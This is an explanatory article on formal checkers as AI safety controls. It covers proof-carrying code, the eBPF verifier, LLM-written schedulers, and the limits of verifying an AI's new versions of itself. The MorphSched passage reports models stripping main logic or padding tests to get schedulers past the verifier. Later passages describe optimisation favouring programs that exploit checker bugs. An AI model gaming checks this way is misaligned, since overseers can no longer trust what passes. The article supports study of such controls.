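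LLVM's developers removed support for Native Client's instruction bundles in July 2025, and LFI's developers then proposed a simpler version for x86. One reviewer did not oppose the proposal but worried that LFI, like Native Client, would have only one user. LLVM's developers had taken more than five years to remove Native Client's code after Google deprecated it.

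## What does the record say about machine-written code?

A checker's result depends only on the code, so a host can apply the same checker whether a person or an AI model wrote the program. Some researchers want to base the safety of advanced AI on such checkers. An AI system could use any method to write programs, including new versions of itself, as long as a small trusted checker decided what ran.

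In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that AI systems would discover useful algorithms and write them as proof-carrying code, and that powerful processors would run only that code. They argue that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem, and that cheap, reliable hardware can check its proofs. People could then rely on a proof without trusting the system that wrote it.

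The proposal depends on several assumptions, and existing checkers provide evidence about each.

| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Checking is much easier than producing | BCF's proof checker has about 5,000 lines, while solvers have over 500,000 |
| The checker accepts nothing unsafe | Proved for RockSalt and LFI, but false for the eBPF verifier and BCF's checker |
| The processor runs what the checker approved | Compiler bugs and Rowhammer broke this |
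| The host handles the program's output safely | Native Client's proxy had ten flaws in one review |
| The policy rules out the harm people fear | Existing policies cover memory, jumps and sometimes termination |

AI researchers disagree mostly about the policy.

### Can anyone write the policy?

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specifications, with help from AI. They postpone the question of how to formalise a requirement such as not driving humanity extinct, and suggest starting with easier ones, such as preventing anyone from getting into a computer without valid credentials. But they also want DNA synthesis machines to operate only with a proof of safety.

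Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, replies that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He sees substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the program, and between the program and the real world. A proof closes only the second gap. For instance, a machine could provably refuse every sequence on a list of known viruses and still make a new virus.

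A related approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, adds a mathematical model of the world and requires a proof that the AI system is safe according to that model. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the model matches the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic descriptions, and doubts that verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a supporter of the approach, calls these two the most substantive published critiques its author knows of.

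The forum post *The Verification Gap* cites Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, to argue that no algorithm can guarantee the safety of general-purpose AI. It also claims that a safety check must be as complex as the system it oversees. RockSalt is a counterexample to the second claim, at least for confinement, since fewer than 100 lines of C and some tables can check a program of any size. Rice's theorem, like Turing's, still allows a sound checker that rejects some safe programs.

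A comment under Dickson's essay, apparently by Omohundro, says that engineers should design systems whose safety can be verified. Software fault isolation does this by adding a mask that forces any address into the sandbox. Nobody knows of a similar operation that would make any DNA sequence harmless, so the critics' objection is much stronger for biology than for memory access.

### Schedulers written by language models

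Language models already write programs that the eBPF verifier checks against a much more modest policy. Since version 6.12, Linux has let administrators load an eBPF program as the scheduler, which decides what each processor core runs next.

In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked the coding agent Claude Code to write a simple scheduler from scratch. One of three attempts worked, and the successful attempt took 33 minutes and cost $6. Their system, SchedCP, gives agents a library of existing schedulers and tools for measuring the workload. Agents using it produced a new scheduler in about 2.5 minutes for 45 cents. These experiments used a model from 2025, so the failures are weak evidence about current models.

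SchedCP supplements the eBPF verifier with a second analysis that looks for schedulers that treat tasks unfairly or never let some of them run, which the verifier does not check. It then tests the scheduler in a small virtual machine. If the scheduler passes, SchedCP introduces it gradually and restores the old one if performance drops. The agent never needs administrator rights.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *MorphSched*, used GPT-5.5 to write schedulers for particular combinations of programs and machines. When the verifier rejects a scheduler, MorphSched passes the error to the model and prompts it for a repair. If the repairs keep failing, MorphSched returns to an earlier version and gives the model instructions on what not to try again. Without this, models tended to keep adding redundant tests or to remove the main logic to get the scheduler accepted.

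In a sample of 69 attempts to generate a scheduler, 12 failed to compile or pass the verifier, 33 passed but missed the performance target, and 24 met it. So most of the schedulers that the verifier accepted did not perform well enough to use.

A scheduler that makes a web server respond faster by starving everything else on the machine of processor time would still pass the verifier. Zhang and colleagues therefore also required background programs to keep a set share of their usual speed. The final schedulers beat Linux's default in all 120 combinations, by 26.5 percent on average. For servers, the measure was the response time that 99 percent of requests stay within, and in a few cases this improved while the average response time got worse.

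### Nine bugs the verifier had no rule against

In *HEIMDALL*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate eBPF programs from C to Rust. In the process they found bugs in nine of the original C programs, all of which pass the verifier.

| Program | Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| bashreadline | Sends an 84-byte record without clearing it first | Old kernel data reaches a user program |
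| filetop | Copies 4,096 bytes for every file name, however short | About 4 KB of neighbouring kernel memory can leak |
| BMC | Returns 2, which means "pass" at one hook and "drop" at another | Drops packets it should let through |
| Katran | Uses `=` where it needs `==` | Overwrites a protocol number instead of comparing it |

The first two reveal where the kernel is in memory, which Linux randomises to make attacks harder. The verifier allows the mistake in bashreadline by design, because tracing programs with CAP_PERFMON may read uninitialised stack memory. In filetop, the verifier can check that the copy fits in the destination, but it cannot determine how long the file name is. Developers have fixed eight of the nine bugs. The remaining one is in BMC, whose developers have not been active since 2021.

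Heimdall first checks that the Rust translation of a C program compiles, passes the kernel's verifier and follows a set of rules about safe library functions. It then works out formulas for what the two versions return, store and send on every path, and a solver searches for an input on which they differ. If there is none, the translation passes.

If the solver finds such an input, a language model judges whether the translation is wrong or has corrected a bug in the C program. If the model decides the translation is wrong, Heimdall tries again. If it decides the C program has a bug, the process stops and a developer decides. A mistaken judgement can therefore waste time but cannot get a bad translation certified.

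Dasu and colleagues obtained proofs for 109 of 115 programs, at about $3 each on average. The proofs assume that every call to a kernel function succeeds and that uninitialised memory contains zeros. Without these assumptions, a Rust version that fixed the leak in bashreadline would count as different from the original.

They also asked ordinary coding agents to translate 51 of the programs and stop when they believed the result was equivalent. Every translation compiled, and 71 to 96 percent passed the kernel's verifier, depending on the model. Only 12 to 22 percent were provably equivalent to the original, although some of the others differed only in where they stored data. Passing the verifier was therefore weak evidence that a machine-written program was correct. With access to Heimdall's separate correctness checks, the best of these models produced equivalent translations of 50 of the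 51 programs.

Heimdall can compare two programs, but it has no description of what the author wanted the program to do. If the translation repeats a mistake in the C program, Heimdall will miss it unless the mistake breaks one of the rules on its short list of general rules.

### When the producer keeps trying

MorphSched and Heimdall submit one candidate after another and use each rejection to improve the next. This matters if the checker has a rare flaw. If, as an invented example, one in a billion randomly generated programs were unsafe but accepted, the chance of at least one among *n* independent candidates would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ.

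| Candidates | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 63% |
| 10 billion | 99.995% |

Feedback can make these programs more common among the candidates. If it made them a thousand times as common, a million attempts would give a 63 percent chance of producing at least one.

The figure of one in a billion depends as much on how someone generates the programs as on the checker, which always gives the same program the same verdict. For example, the eBPF bug that Paul used in 2020 involved, in its simplest form, a range whose two limits had the same lower 32 bits. Two random 64-bit numbers match this way about once in 4.3 billion pairs, but anyone who understands the faulty function can write down such a pair immediately.

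An unsafe program that gets past a checker by accident will often do nothing worse than crash the machine, while someone searching deliberately would recognise the flaw and exploit it. Automatic optimisation can fall between these cases by favouring programs that benefit from a flaw no one was looking for. If a system keeps whichever scheduler runs fastest, and a checker bug lets one scheduler skip a necessary test, the system may keep that scheduler because of the bug.

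Random testing can't show that a checker never fails. Suppose a checker passes 64 million random tests, as many as Keel's developers ran on their proof checker. Without a proof, this would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about one in 21 million. At that rate, a billion similar submissions would produce about 47 failures. The tests are even weaker evidence about programs designed to fool the checker. A checker that has been proved sound never fails, however many programs it receives, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

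A host could also limit the number of submissions or return only "accepted" or "rejected". Either measure would slow down an attacker but also hurt honest producers. For example, language models repaired more rejected eBPF programs when they received bpfix's explanation of what had gone wrong.

### Cheaper attacks and cheaper proofs

Capable models make it easier to find bugs in checkers and the code around them. The Bytecode Alliance reported 11 security flaws from its three-week AI search of Wasmtime, and attackers can run similar searches. *Keel* used AI tools to compare its formal specification with the C code of BCF's proof checker, and used other means to confirm each bug it reported.

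Whether developers or attackers gain more depends on how often the checker's code changes. The developers of a small, stable checker can search it thoroughly for bugs before release, and the bugs they fix stay fixed. The eBPF verifier changes so often that its developers have to keep searching new versions, while an attacker needs only one bug in a version that people still use.

Models also reduce the work of writing proofs. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, was part of a project that took about 20 person-years, and it has over 100,000 lines for about 10,000 lines of C. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to suggest the next step of such a proof. The proof assistant Isabelle tries each suggestion, other tools discard steps that lead to false claims, and the search continues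 from the most promising partial proof. Repeated attempts like these are dangerous when a checker is flawed, but here a wrong suggestion only wastes time.

The method proved up to 77.6 percent of the seL4 theorems in a benchmark on which an earlier system had proved fewer than 10 percent. It reduced the proof writing experts had to do by 79.8 percent on average. But He and colleagues started from theorems that people had already stated, so they did not automate deciding what to prove.

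Keel's developers divided the work in much the same way. They chose the design and the theorems, and Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write the programs and proofs. The developers rely on Lean, not on the AI tools, for the correctness of the proofs. The AI tools also helped write the program that prints the verified checker as C. Lean's proofs do not cover this program, but it is short enough for a person to review.

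People also have to read what the theorems state. A theorem that starts from an impossible assumption is true whatever it concludes, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A reviewer can skip Keel's long proofs but still has to read the definitions and the final claim.

### New versions of the AI system itself

If an AI system proposes a new version of one of its own programs, a confinement checker can verify that the new version will write only to its own memory, and therefore cannot overwrite the checker or the record of what it has done. The checker can also restrict which outside routines the program may call.

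But a new version of a neural network may differ from the old one only in its weights, the numbers that training produces. A confinement checker treats weights as data, and the code that multiplies them is unchanged, so the checker gives the same result even if the system now behaves completely differently. Hatfield-Dodds adds that even a small model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for current verification tools.

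Tegmark and Omohundro accept that the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify easily. They instead expect AI systems to write ordinary programs or extract them from neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that these programs could match machine learning at what it does best. If he is right, developers who insisted on using them would fall behind competitors who did not.

If a new version of a program is supposed to do the same thing faster, an equivalence check like Heimdall's can go further than confinement and prove that the new version still gives the same answers. The check cannot approve a version meant to make better decisions, because some of its answers have to differ from the old ones. Developers then have to rely on tests, which cover only the situations and measures they chose.

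Neither check can show that the new version pursues the goal its developers intended. To prove that, the developers would need to state the goal precisely enough for a checker. An equivalence proof shows only that the new program behaves like the old one, so if the old one pursued the wrong goal, the new one does too.
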